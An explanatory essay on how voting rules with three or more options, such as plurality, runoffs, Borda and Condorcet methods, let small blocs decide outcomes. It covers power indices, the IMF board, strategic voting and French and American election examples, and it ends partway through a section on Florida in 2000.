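# How voting rules with three or more options give small blocs decisive influence

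## What changes when a group votes on more than two options?

A voting rule is a procedure that turns the ballots of a group, such as a parliament, shareholder meeting or hiring panel, into a decision. Social choice theory, the study of how these rules behave, began in eighteenth-century France. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how to pick a winner from more than two candidates, and theorists still have not settled the argument. With three or more options, sensible rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. A bloc, meaning a set of voters who cast their ballots the same way, can then decide the result even when other blocs are much larger.

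### Two options

With two options, each voter names one, and the option with more than half the votes wins. Kenneth May gave the classic defence of this majority rule in 1952, when he proved that it is the only rule that meets four conditions together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains these conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both options alike, and respond positively to votes, meaning that extra support never hurts an option and breaks a tie in its favour. Miller (2004), in lecture notes on single-winner elections, also points out that in a two-way contest no voter can improve the result by voting for the option they like less.

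In a vote between two options, a bloc matters only if it can tip the majority. If eleven members of a fourteen-member committee split 6 to 5, the remaining three can pick the winner by voting together, but if the eleven split 8 to 3, the three can't change the result. A small bloc can therefore be decisive without a third option. If the committee instead consists of groups of 6, 5 and 3 that each vote as one, any two groups have the eight votes needed for a majority, so the group of 3 has as much leverage as the group of 6. Under most voting rules, the groups' leverage is no longer equal once there is a third option.

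### One committee, five winners

Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, gave this committee five candidates for a job and the following rankings.

| Members | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 6 | *a d e c b* |
| 5 | *b c d e a* |
| 3 | *c e d b a* |

Theorists call the full list of everybody's rankings a profile. We assume for now that all fourteen members vote sincerely, so each ballot reflects the member's true preferences.

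Under plurality, which most British and American elections use, each voter names one option and the option named most often wins. Suppose 14 members vote to fill a job. Candidate *a* gets 6 votes, *b* gets 5 and *c* gets 3, so *a* gets the job even though the other 8 members rank *a* last.

A two-round runoff, the system for French presidential elections, adds a second vote between the top two options when none has a majority in the first round. Here those are *a* and *b*. The group of 3, whose favourite has been eliminated, prefers *b* to *a*, so *b* wins by 8 to 6.

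Instant runoff requires voters to vote only once, because they rank the options. The option with the fewest first places drops out, its ballots transfer to the next remaining choice, and the process repeats until an option has a majority. In the committee, *d* and *e* drop out immediately because nobody ranked them first. Then *c* drops out. Its three ballots rank *e* and *d* next, but both are already out, so the ballots transfer to *b*, which again wins 8 to 6.

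Two-round and instant runoffs always pick the same winner when there are three candidates, but they can disagree when there are four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 19 voters: 7 rank the candidates A B C D, 5 rank them B C D A, 4 rank them D B C A, and 3 rank them C D A B. In a two-round runoff, A and B advance, and A wins 10 to 9 because C's three supporters prefer A to B. In an instant runoff, C is eliminated first and those three ballots move to D, raising D's total from 4 to 7. B is now last with 5 and is eliminated. B's ballots also move to D, who beats A 12 to 7.

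Condorcet proposed comparing the options in pairs. An option that beats every other in head-to-head majority votes is the Condorcet winner. In the hiring committee, that is *c*, who beats *a*, *d* and *e* by 8 to 6 each and *b* by 9 to 5, though only three members rank *c* first. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner, so a complete voting rule also needs a fallback for them.

Borda preferred to count points. Each ballot gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, so with five candidates a first place is worth 4 points and a last place is worth none. Candidate *d* gets 18 points from the group of 6, 10 from the group of 5 and 6 from the group of 3, for a total of 34. Candidate *c* gets 33, *e* 26, *a* 24 and *b* 23. So *d* wins, even though no voter ranked it first.

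That leaves *e*, who can win under approval voting, where each voter approves as many options as they like and the option with the most approvals wins. A voter's ranking alone doesn't determine their ballot, because it doesn't show where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable. Suppose the group of 6 approves *a*, *d* and *e*, the group of 5 approves only *b*, and the group of 3 approves *c* and *e*. Then *e* wins with 9 approvals, against 6 each for *a* and *d*. If everybody approves only their favourite, *a* wins, just as under plurality. If the group of 5 then adds *c*, *c* wins with 8. Each of the five candidates can win, depending on where voters draw the line, without anyone misrepresenting their ranking. Miller found the same effect in a three-party example and called approval voting "highly indeterminate".

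The table below gives the place of each winner in each group's ranking, with the approval lines that elect *e*.

| Rule | Winner | For the 6 | For the 5 | For the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | *a* | 1st | 5th | 5th |
| Runoff, either kind | *b* | 5th | 1st | 4th |
| Head-to-head votes | *c* | 4th | 2nd | 1st |
| Borda count | *d* | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Approval | *e* | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |

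The winner ranges from the smallest group's favourite candidate to its least favourite, depending only on the voting rule. Kurz and colleagues remark that the group of 6 should have argued for plurality, the group of 5 for a runoff and the group of 3 for pairwise comparisons.

Real elections sometimes resemble this example. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) re-examines the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The Republican Kurt Wright would have won under plurality, the Progressive Bob Kiss won under instant runoff, the rule in force, and the Democrat Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. But Burlington is well known partly because it is unusual. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) covers 421 American ranked-choice elections, and instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 1.1% of those that had one. Although the hiring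 committee example shows that voting rules can disagree, it doesn't indicate how often they do in public elections.

### Strategic voting and being pivotal

All these counts assumed sincere ballots. A strategic voter casts the ballot they expect to bring the best result, given how the others are likely to vote. Under plurality, for example, if the group of 3 votes sincerely for *c*, its least favorite, *a*, wins. If it votes for *b* instead, *b* wins by 8 to 6.

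The Borda count is even more vulnerable to strategic voting, since *d* leads *c* by only one point. One member of the group of 3 could move *d* from third place to last by submitting the ranking *c e b a d*. That takes 2 points from *d*, so *c* wins 33 to 32. But the group of 6 prefers *d* to *c* and can respond by ranking *c* last, which puts *d* back in front. Miller describes a Borda contest in which such manoeuvres and countermanoeuvres elect a candidate whom every voter ranks below one of the losers. Under mild assumptions, no rule for three or more options entirely removes the incentive to vote strategically.

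A voter or bloc is pivotal if changing its ballot, with all other ballots fixed, would change the result. In these examples, the lone member who demotes *d* is pivotal under Borda, and the group of 3 is pivotal under plurality.

Under this definition, several blocs can be pivotal at once. In the plurality vote, the group of 6 could elect *b* by switching to *b*, and the group of 5 could elect *c* by switching to *c*. It is therefore true that the group of 3 "decided" that election, but equally true of the other two groups. Whether a bloc is pivotal also depends on the rule as well as on its size. Suppose 11 of the 14 members put *a* first and *d* second. Under plurality, either runoff rule, or head-to-head votes, the remaining three cannot change the result. Under Borda, they can still defeat *a* by ranking *d* first and *a* last, which gives *d* 45 points and *a* 44.

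### Three ways a small bloc can matter

People who complain about small groups deciding elections tend to run together three different situations.

A small bloc can decide a vote by tipping a close contest between larger ones. This is the only way it can do so with two options, and it remains possible with more. In the runoff between *a* and *b*, the other groups split 6 to 5, so the group of 3 decides the result. It picks *b*, which is only its fourth choice. Kurz and colleagues distinguish a voter's influence, the sensitivity of the result to that voter's preferences, from success, which is getting an outcome that matches them. In the runoff, the group of 3 has a lot of influence but little success. It does better in *c*'s four head-to-head contests, where the groups of 6 and 5 are always on opposite sides, so the group of 3 can decide all four in favour of *c*, its first choice.

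A bloc may instead draw votes away from an option similar to its own. In one of Miller's examples, 60% of voters are Democrats and 40% are Republicans. Two Democrats run, with 35% and 25% support, and every Democrat prefers either of them to the Republican. Under plurality the Republican wins with 40%. If the weaker Democrat had stayed out, the stronger one would have won 60 to 40, so the 25% bloc has brought about the outcome it likes least. When similar options lose because they divide their support, this is called vote splitting, and a losing option whose presence changes the winner is called a spoiler. Voters know about this danger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people who ranked the third-party candidate Ralph Nader first in the 2000 American presidential election voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore.

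A bloc may also get its favourite option because its opponents are divided, even though a majority ranks that option last. This happens with the Republicans in the same example and with the group of 6 in the hiring committee's plurality vote. Such a bloc is usually the largest single one, and is small only compared with the coalition that failed to form against it. If the Democrats hold a primary first, or if the rule includes a runoff, the 60% get their way.

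I think most of the confusion lies between the last two, because the same set of ballots produces both.

### Majority cycles

Head-to-head votes avoid some of these problems, but Condorcet noticed that they can fail to produce a winner, even with only three voters.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A B C |
| 2 | B C A |
| 3 | C A B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each voter has an orderly ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. The same happens in any group that divides into thirds with these rankings.

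A cycle lets a small number of voters change the outcome. Any one of the three voters can end the cycle by swapping their top two options, which makes their second choice the Condorcet winner. Whoever sets the agenda has even more power, because the order of the votes determines the winner. If the group votes on A against B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with C against A, B wins.

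Cycles are rare in large public elections. Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they examined. Only about 74% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service had one, though some of the others may have had tied pairs and no cycle. The polls with a winner averaged 33 ballots and 9 options, which is closer to a committee vote than a general election is.

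One of the two American exceptions was a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis with roughly 10,000 voters. In head-to-head comparisons, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, forming a cycle. Worlobah won the seat under instant runoff. If eight voters who ranked Worlobah immediately above Arab had swapped them, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner.

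## How can the influence of a bloc be measured when there are three or more options?

Whether a bloc is pivotal depends on how everybody else votes. In the hiring committee, the group of 3 could decide the plurality vote only because the other two groups wanted different candidates. To compare voting rules, we need a measure that doesn't depend on one set of preferences, and the usual approach is to average over all possible preference profiles.

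### The Penrose-Banzhaf index

Lionel Penrose proposed such an average for two options in 1946, and John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965. The Penrose-Banzhaf index is the chance that a bloc's vote decides the result if each of the other blocs is equally likely to vote for either option, regardless of what the rest do. With *n* blocs, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and the index is the fraction of those ways in which the bloc is pivotal.

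With groups of 6, 5 and 3 members, any two groups can vote in four ways. They disagree in two of those, which leaves the decision to the third group. Each group's index is therefore 1/2, even though the largest has twice as many members as the smallest.

A bloc can also have votes but no influence. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) gives the example of four blocs with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. The first three each have an index of 1/2. The bloc of 2 has an index of zero because its votes never turn a losing side into a winning one; even if it joins the bloc of 12, the other two blocs win by 15 votes to 14.

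Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, distinguish this kind of power, influence over a decision, from a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide. They regard the Shapley-Shubik index, published in 1954, as a measure of the share. It gives each bloc in the committee 1/3, since shares must add up to one. Penrose-Banzhaf scores don't have to add up to one, and here they total 1.5, because several blocs can be pivotal in the same vote. When a committee chooses a policy or a person, the result applies to everyone, however they voted, so influence is more relevant than a share of a prize.

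### Extending the index to more options

Bolger (1986) and Chua, Ueng and Huang (2002) extended power indices to votes with several candidates. In their models, each voter names one candidate, which suits plurality but not rules that use whole rankings, such as the Borda count. Kurz and colleagues removed the restriction to naming one candidate.

A bloc's influence can be measured as the chance that the winner changes when the bloc switches to a different ranking. Each bloc's initial ranking is drawn at random, with every ranking equally likely and independent of the other blocs' rankings. Theorists call this assumption impartial culture. One bloc's ranking is then replaced with a different one, also picked at random, and the winners before and after the switch are compared under the same voting rule. All members of a bloc switch together, so a change by the group of 6 alters six ballots.

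Even a dictator, meaning a bloc whose favourite always wins, wouldn't score 1 on this raw measure. With three options there are five other rankings a bloc could switch to, and one of them merely swaps its second and third choices. A dictator therefore changes the winner 4/5 of the time. Kurz and colleagues divide every bloc's chance by the dictator's chance, which gives bloc *i* the score

$$I_i=\frac{\sum_{P}\sum_{P_i'}\Delta(P;P_i')}{(m!)^n\,\bigl(m!-(m-1)!\bigr)}$$

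Here *m* is the number of options, *n* is the number of blocs, and *m*! is the number of possible rankings (6 for three options, 24 for four). The sums run over every profile *P* and every ranking *P*ᵢ′ that the bloc could submit instead. Δ is 1 if switching to *P*ᵢ′ changes the winner and 0 otherwise. The term in the large brackets is the number of switches that would give the bloc a new favourite. A bloc that can never change the winner scores 0 and a dictator scores 1. With two options, the formula reduces to the Penrose-Banzhaf index.

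In one profile under Borda with three options, the group of 6 ranks them *b c a*, the group of 5 *a b c* and the group of 3 *c b a*, so *b* wins with 20 points against 12 for *c* and 10 for *a*. Each group could switch to five other rankings. The group of 6 would change the winner with four of them, the group of 5 with three and the group of 3 with none. Repeating this for all 216 profiles gives scores of 0.681, 0.597 and 0.361 respectively. The groups had equal influence with two options, but with three the smallest has about half the influence of the largest.

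### Plurality and runoff scores by hand

For simpler rules, we can calculate the scores by hand. A bloc's score is the chance that the winner changes when the bloc redraws its ranking at random, divided by the same chance for a dictator. The redraw is from all possible rankings, including the current one, so a dictator changes the winner with probability 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of options. This is the chance that the dictator's new favourite differs from the old one.

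Under plurality, the groups of 5 and 3 outvote the group of 6 by 8 to 6 if they name the same option. If they name different options, the group of 6 gets its favourite. The group of 6 therefore decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. Two random favourites among *m* options differ with probability 1 − 1/*m*, so the group of 6 has a score of 1 − 1/*m*.

The group of 5 can't affect the result if the groups of 6 and 3 agree. If they disagree, which again has probability 1 − 1/*m*, the group of 5 elects the group of 3's favourite by voting for it, and any other vote elects the group of 6's favourite. A redraw therefore changes the winner only if exactly one of the two draws matches the group of 3's favourite, which has probability 2 × (1/*m*) × (1 − 1/*m*). Multiplying the two probabilities and dividing by 1 − 1/*m* gives a score of 2(*m* − 1)/*m*². By the same reasoning, the group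 of 3 gets the same score, despite having two fewer members.

In a two-round runoff, the group of 3 is again powerless if the groups of 6 and 5 share a favourite, because 11 votes are a majority. If their favourites differ, the group of 3 always chooses between them. It either votes for one of them in the first round, which gives that option a majority, or votes for another option and picks between the two in the second round. A redraw reverses the group's preference between those two options half the time, so its score is exactly 1/2, however many options there are.

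The larger groups do slightly better, because each partly controls which options the group of 3 chooses between. Averaging over the group of 3's possible rankings gives both larger groups a score of (2*m* − 1)/(3*m*). This is 5/9 with three options and approaches 2/3 as the number of options grows.

### Five rules compared

Kurz and colleagues computed the scores for plurality, runoff, Borda, Copeland and Schulze. Copeland's rule elects the option that beats the most others head-to-head. Schulze's rule also starts from head-to-head votes, but uses the size of the majorities to settle cycles. Each cell gives the scores of the groups of 6, 5 and 3, in that order.

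| Rule | Three options | Four options | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.667, 0.444, 0.444 | 0.750, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.800, 0.320, 0.320 |
| Two-round runoff | 0.556, 0.556, 0.500 | 0.583, 0.583, 0.500 | 0.600, 0.600, 0.500 |
| Borda | 0.681, 0.597, 0.361 | 0.737, 0.625, 0.364 | 0.763, 0.646, 0.384 |
| Copeland | 0.551, 0.551, 0.551 | 0.585, 0.585, 0.585 | 0.610, 0.610, 0.610 |
| Schulze | 0.597, 0.528, 0.528 | 0.658, 0.543, 0.543 | 0.701, 0.552, 0.552 |

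A 2020 revision by Kurz and colleagues adds instant runoff, which has the same scores as the two-round version. With only three blocs voting sincerely, the two systems always elect the same option.

Under plurality, each extra option shifts influence towards the largest group, because the other two groups become less likely to agree on a favourite. As the number of options grows, the largest group's score approaches 1 and the others' scores approach 0. A runoff prevents this by reducing the contest to two options. Copeland's rule keeps the groups' influence exactly equal, because any two groups form a majority in every head-to-head vote, just as they do when there are only two options.

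Schulze's rule gives the group of 6 a small advantage. In a three-way cycle, the narrowest majority is always 8 to 6, with the groups of 5 and 3 outvoting the group of 6. Schulze's rule effectively sets that result aside, so the group of 6 gets its favourite.

Borda is the worst of the five rules for the group of 3 when there are three or four options. The number of points a group can move is proportional to its size, so the group of 3 can move only half as many as the group of 6. Borda is also unusually sensitive to the exact sizes of the blocs. In *Weighted Committee Games*, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019) count two sets of weights as the same committee if, after any relabelling of the blocs, they produce the same winner from every combination of rankings. Three blocs choosing among three options can form 51 different committees under Borda. Under plurality, even four blocs can form only 36.

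That sensitivity can help a small bloc facing a much larger one. A bloc with more than half the votes is a dictator under plurality, both runoff rules and Copeland. Kurz and colleagues show that under Borda with three options, a bloc needs more than two thirds of the votes to be a dictator. With five options the threshold rises to four fifths, which is why the 11 committee members who agreed on *a* in the earlier Borda example, 79% of the total, could still lose to the other three members.

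The scores also depend on what we count. Kurz and colleagues mention two alternatives that agree with their index when there are two options but not when there are more. One counts how often a bloc could change the winner at all, and the other counts how many different winners it could produce.

Under plurality, the choice of measure makes a big difference. Whenever the groups of 6 and 3 disagree, the group of 5 can change the winner by joining or abandoning the group of 3. It is therefore pivotal with probability 1 − 1/*m*, as are the groups of 6 and 3. This probability rises from 2/3 with three options to 4/5 with five. But when a smaller group is pivotal, it can only choose between two winners, while the group of 6 can elect any option. Adding options under plurality therefore makes small groups pivotal more often but gives them less control over who wins.

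### Choosing the head of the IMF

Kurz and colleagues also applied their index to the International Monetary Fund. Its Executive Board has 24 members, who each represent one country or a group of countries. Their votes depend mostly on financial contributions. The board chooses the Fund's Managing Director from a shortlist of up to three candidates by a "majority of the votes cast". The Fund hasn't said what that means if no candidate gets more than half, and it did not clarify this when Kurz and colleagues asked, so they simulated three possible readings, using the voting weights in force after a 2016 reform.

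| Board member | Share of votes | Plurality | Copeland | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.47% | 0.703 | 0.679 | 0.665 |
| Japan | 6.13% | 0.199 | 0.216 | 0.223 |
| Group led by India | 3.04% | 0.099 | 0.109 | 0.115 |
| Group led by DR Congo | 1.62% | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.062 |

The United States' influence is greatest under plurality and smallest under a runoff, while the reverse is true for all 23 other members. The United States has about 10 times as many votes as the group led by the Democratic Republic of Congo, but its influence score is 13 times as high under plurality and 11 times as high under a runoff.

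Governments have fought hard over even smaller differences than these. The 2016 reform moved votes from the United States and Western Europe to emerging economies after years of negotiation. Kurz and colleagues found that, for 20 of the 24 members, the choice between voting methods affects influence more than the reform did. The exceptions are China, Saudi Arabia and the groups led by Brazil and the Netherlands.

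The United States gets 70% of a dictator's influence from 16% of the votes because the simulation treats the other 23 members as independent. Their votes therefore tend to spread fairly evenly over the three candidates, and a bloc of 16% can often decide the winner. Real board members have allies, and the board tries to choose by consensus. Kurz and colleagues say their figures describe the starting conditions that the voting weights create and don't predict anyone's influence over the next appointment.

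### The dispute over random voting

Impartial culture is an unrealistic assumption, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether that matters. Most of the argument concerns two-option indices, but the extension to more options uses the same assumption. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002) argue in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* that power indices, though they may look like mathematical definitions, ultimately depend on statistical models of voting.

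Gelman and colleagues tested the model against election results. If voters choose between two parties by independent coin flips, the typical percentage margin should shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* as the number of voters *n* grows, so large elections should be very close. In state-level results for American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the margin shrank far more slowly, roughly in proportion to *n* to the power −0.16. The relationship was similarly weak in elections for state legislatures, both chambers of Congress and European national governments.

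The reason is that voters don't decide independently. A recession or a scandal shifts millions in the same direction. To check this explanation, Gelman and colleagues took presidential results by congressional district, removed the national swing and grouped the districts at random into artificial states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected if every voter flipped a coin.

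This affects how likely a single vote is to decide an election. If votes were coin flips, a voter in an electorate 100 times larger would be 10 times less likely to be decisive. Across all the elections they studied, Gelman and colleagues estimate that the chance falls roughly as *n* to the power −0.9, where *n* is the number of voters, which makes that voter about 60 times less likely to be decisive. Penrose used the coin-flip figure to argue that a nation of 400 million should have only ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million. Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes roughly in proportion to population are fair.

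Felsenthal and Machover gave the standard defence in 2000, answering critics who objected to using power indices for the European Union. They argued that an index measures the decision rule as an "empty shell", without the people who fill it. Governments and alliances change, so anyone designing a constitution should ignore current preferences. Analysts who want to measure actual power can add information about actual preferences later.

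Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution shouldn't depend on who currently agrees with whom. But they point out that treating all voters equally doesn't require treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can treat every voter the same and still allow for the swings that occur in every electoral system they examined. This argument counts against using the index to set voting weights for populations of very different sizes, but it has less force when we compare voting rules for a fixed committee.

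We can see why from the hiring committee with three options. Suppose the group of 3 still ranks the options at random, but the groups of 6 and 5 have different favourites in a fraction *q* of votes. The group of 3's score is then 0.75*q* under a runoff and 0.67*q* under plurality. Under impartial culture, *q* is 2/3, which gives the 0.500 and 0.444 in the table. But the scores can range from zero, if the larger groups always have the same favourite, to 0.75 and 0.67, if they never do. The index is therefore a poor guide to the group of 3's actual influence, although a runoff gives the group more influence than plurality does whenever *q* is above zero.

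Kurz and colleagues define a second index, which instead assumes that blocs are more likely to share a ranking than they would be by chance. With two options it equals the Shapley-Shubik index, so each group in the committee scores 1/3, down from 1/2. The scores are lower because blocs that think alike split evenly less often, leaving fewer close votes to decide. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) takes known alliances as given and applies its index to the IMF as of March 2025, but only for decisions with two outcomes.

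Some experimental evidence supports the standard indices. In *Standard Voting Power Indices Work*, subjects who controlled blocs of votes bargained in supervised online chat rooms designed to keep out other political influences. Two standard indices matched the power the blocs had in practice, while other indices and simple proportionality didn't. But the experiment removed the shared loyalties and swings that Gelman and colleagues blame for the indices' failure in real elections, so the two results are compatible.

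### Strategic voting and rules without an index

The index also assumes sincere voting. This is a bigger problem for plurality than for the other rules, because under plurality the smaller groups lose influence by failing to coordinate. With 100 options, the formulas give the group of 6 a score of 0.99 and the other groups about 0.02 each. In a real committee, the groups of 5 and 3 would notice that they kept losing and agree on a candidate. So the plurality scores probably overstate the largest bloc's advantage when the other groups know each other's preferences and can talk.

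Kurz and colleagues say that their method could in principle handle strategic voters, but this would first require working out how each group votes in response to the others for every profile, which is usually hard. The existing index already covers part of the problem because it counts any change of ballot that alters the result, whether the bloc has changed its mind, made a mistake, sold its vote or misreported its preferences. It doesn't measure whether the bloc benefits from the change.

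Later work has studied similar rules. *Weighted scoring committees* (Mayer and Napel, 2021) analyzes rules that award points to options by their position in each voter's ranking, such as plurality and Borda. *Influence, Success and Manipulation in Weighted Committee Voting* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2022) extends the approach to how often blocs get what they want and how often they can gain by misreporting their preferences.

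The formula takes only rankings as input, so it doesn't cover approval voting. An index for approval voting would need a further assumption about how far down their rankings voters approve options. Kurz and colleagues also leave elections with several winners for future work. An index for those elections would need a rule for whether replacing one member of a five-person council counts as much as replacing all five.

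## When does a small bloc decide a plurality vote?

In any one plurality election, a bloc's power depends on how far ahead the leader is, so even a very small bloc can decide a close contest. Averaged over all possible profiles, however, small blocs have less control over the winner as the number of options grows.

### A 40-30-30 contest

Suppose 100 people vote on three options.

| Voters | Ranking |
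|---|---|
| 40 | C first, then A and B equally |
| 30 | A B C |
| 30 | B A C |

If everyone votes sincerely, C wins with 40 votes, even though the other 60 voters rank it last. Either losing option would beat C by 60 to 40 in a head-to-head vote.

B's supporters can prevent C from winning. If 10 of them vote for A instead, A ties with C at 40, and if 11 do, A wins. In general, a bloc that was going to vote for one losing option can elect another if the bloc is larger than the leader's margin over that other option. The same is true of a bloc that was not going to vote.

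A bloc's size relative to other blocs doesn't determine whether it can decide the vote. In a 48-47-5 contest, the bloc of 5 can choose which of the two leading options wins, but in a 60-30-10 contest, the bloc of 30 can't change the result.

Supporters of a losing option often disagree about their second choice. Suppose B withdraws, and a fraction *p* of its *s* supporters move to A while the rest move to C. A gains *ps* votes and C gains (1 − *p*)*s*, so C's lead over A shrinks by (2*p* − 1)*s*. B was a spoiler if this exceeds C's original lead. Here C leads by 10 votes and B has 30 supporters, so B was a spoiler only if more than two thirds of them prefer A to C.

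C's 40 supporters, like the Republicans in Miller's example, win only because the other 60 voters are divided. In a more extreme example from Scientific American, the winner gets 34% and the other two options get 33% each, so the winner could be the last choice of 66% of voters. With ten options, 11% is enough to win if the other nine split the remaining votes evenly.

New York's 1970 Senate election came close to this pattern. The Conservative James Buckley won with about 39% of the vote against two liberals, Richard Ottinger with 37% and Charles Goodell with 24%. Buckley beat Ottinger by about 2 points, so fewer than a tenth of Goodell's voters could have elected Ottinger by switching to him.

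### Strategic voting and Duverger's law

Goodell's voters had a reason to switch if they preferred Ottinger to Buckley and thought Goodell would lose. Myerson and Weber (1993), in *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, modelled this decision. A single vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place, so a strategic voter weighs each pair of options by the chance that those two will tie. In the 40-30-30 contest, the value of voting for A is proportional to

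$$p_{AC}\,[u(A)-u(C)]+p_{AB}\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

where *p* with two letters is the chance that those two options tie for first, and *u* is how much the voter values an option. The voter makes the same calculation for B and C, and picks the highest.

Suppose one of B's supporters values B at 10, A at 6 and C at 0. C is a serious contender, so a tie for first between A and B is unlikely enough to ignore. A vote for B is then worth 10 times the chance of a tie between B and C, and a vote for A is worth 6 times the chance of a tie between A and C. The voter should switch to A if a tie between A and C is more than about 1.7 times as likely as a tie between B and C.

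In what Myerson and Weber call a voting equilibrium, everybody votes in their own best interest given their beliefs about these chances, and the result justifies those beliefs. An option that comes third should be much less likely to tie for first than the option that comes second. If A's supporters have the mirror image of B's values, the contest has three equilibria.

| What voters expect | A | B | C | Winner |
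|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C are the front-runners | 60 | 0 | 40 | A |
| B and C are the front-runners | 0 | 60 | 40 | B |
| A and B are level behind C | 30 | 30 | 40 | C |

In the first, B's supporters expect B to come last, so they vote for A. B then gets no votes, which confirms the expectation. The second works the same way with A and B reversed. In the third, C is as likely to tie with A as with B, so the supporters of A and B have no reason to leave their favourites. The 60 voters would all be better off if they united, but none can achieve this by switching alone.

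The first two equilibria match Duverger's law. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger argued in the 1950s that plurality favours two-party systems, partly because voters don't want to waste their votes on a candidate who can't win.

The third equilibrium looks fragile. If a poll put A slightly ahead of B, some of B's supporters would move to A, which would widen the gap and persuade more of them to follow. The economist Mark Fey argued in 1997 that the equilibrium is unreasonable because it isn't stable in this sense. The equilibrium is even stranger if A starts with 35 supporters and B with 25. Bouton and Ogden point out in *Ethical Voting in Multicandidate Elections* (2017) that in such cases some supporters of the stronger option have to vote for the weaker one to keep the two level.

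### When coordination fails

Majorities do fail to unite in practice, which the simple model does not explain. The political scientist Gary Cox gave four conditions under which this happens in *Making Votes Count* (1997). Some voters may not be trying to influence the current result, may not know which options are trailing, may be so sure who will win that they see no point in switching, or may care a lot about their favourite and see little difference between the others. In the earlier example, if B's supporters valued A at 1 rather than 6, they would need to think A was ten times as likely as B to tie with C before they switched.

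In earlier models, all voters have the same information about the race, so they abandon the trailing challenger completely. Myatt (2007) assumes that each voter has only imprecise information about the candidates' popularity, and finds that some of the challenger's supporters switch and others don't. This is closer to the 1970 result, in which Goodell kept nearly a quarter of the vote.

Bouton and Ogden's model focuses on how strongly voters prefer one option to another. They assume that each group of supporters votes in whatever way is best for the group as a whole, and that each group's turnout is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If we apply their model to the 40-30-30 contest and everybody who turns out votes sincerely, C wins half the time and A and B win a quarter of the time each. If B's supporters join A, C's chance falls to 29%, but B can no longer win. B's supporters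 should therefore stay with B only if their preference for B over A is at least 85% as strong as their preference for A over C.

Coordination also becomes less likely in this model when the majority is evenly divided or when the minority is smaller and so less of a threat. Unlike Myerson and Weber's model, it never allows both sincere voting and a two-option contest as equilibria for the same electorate. But its assumption about turnout is extreme. If turnout were certain, C would win whenever the majority split its vote, and only then, so B's supporters would gain nothing by continuing to vote for B unless they expected A's supporters to switch to B.

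### French elections with two or three candidates

Strategic voting is hard to measure because election results don't show whom voters preferred. Bouton and Ogden report that studies comparing people's votes with their preferences find 3% to 17% voting for someone other than their favourite. Those figures understate the share of voters who are strategic, since a strategic voter whose favourite is a front-runner has no reason to switch. Studies that correct for this problem estimate that 40% to 85% of voters are strategic.

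*Expressive voting and its cost* (Pons and Tricaud, 2018) avoids the problem by looking only at how people voted when the number of candidates changed. In French parliamentary and local elections, the top two candidates from the first round always qualify for the second. The third qualifies only with votes from more than 12.5% of registered voters. Whoever gets the most votes in the second round wins, so with three candidates it is an ordinary plurality contest.

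Districts where the third candidate got 12.4% should be very similar to districts where the third candidate got 12.6%, except that the second group can have three candidates in the final round. Any jump in the results at the threshold is therefore likely an effect of the third candidate. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. The *Supplement to "Expressive Voting and Its Cost"* (2018) lists 3,799 parliamentary races between 1978 and 2012 and 3,458 local races in 2011 and 2015, for a total of 7,257.

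In *Expressive voting and its costs*, Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre (2019) report that a third candidate raised the share of registered citizens who voted for any candidate by 7.8 percentage points and cut the combined share of the top two by 6.9 points. Together, these imply that the third candidate won the votes of about 15% of registered citizens, with nearly half of that support coming from the top two. The third candidate took votes mainly from whichever of the top two was ideologically closer, which caused the closer candidate to lose in 19.2% of races.

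According to *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, an earlier working paper by Pons and Tricaud (2017), that last figure covers only races in which the three candidates had different political orientations and the third candidate was to the left or right of both the others and unlikely to finish in the top two. In these races, most of the third candidate's supporters had the same second choice, and the defeated candidate was the Condorcet winner.

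Lack of information can't easily explain these findings. Voters had seen the first-round results a week earlier, and the effect was just as strong when those results showed the third candidate had little chance. Pons and Tricaud conclude that many people vote expressively, meaning they value supporting their favourite even if it helps the candidate they like least. Expressive voting is the first of Cox's conditions.

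The candidates could have prevented the split by withdrawing. When the third candidate was on the same side as one of the top two, their parties usually had an agreement that the third would drop out. Withdrawals were rare when the third candidate had a different political orientation from both.

I think this study is the best evidence that vote splitting changes results, but it covers only strong third candidates. If 60% of registered citizens vote, the qualifying threshold equals 21% of the votes cast. The study doesn't show how often a candidate with 2% or 3% spoils an election.

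### Florida in 2000

The most famous case of a minor candidate changing the result is the 2000 American presidential election. George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes in Florida and so won the presidency. Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, received 97,488 votes there. If all of Nader's voters had chosen between Bush and Gore, Gore would have needed only 50.3% of their votes to win.

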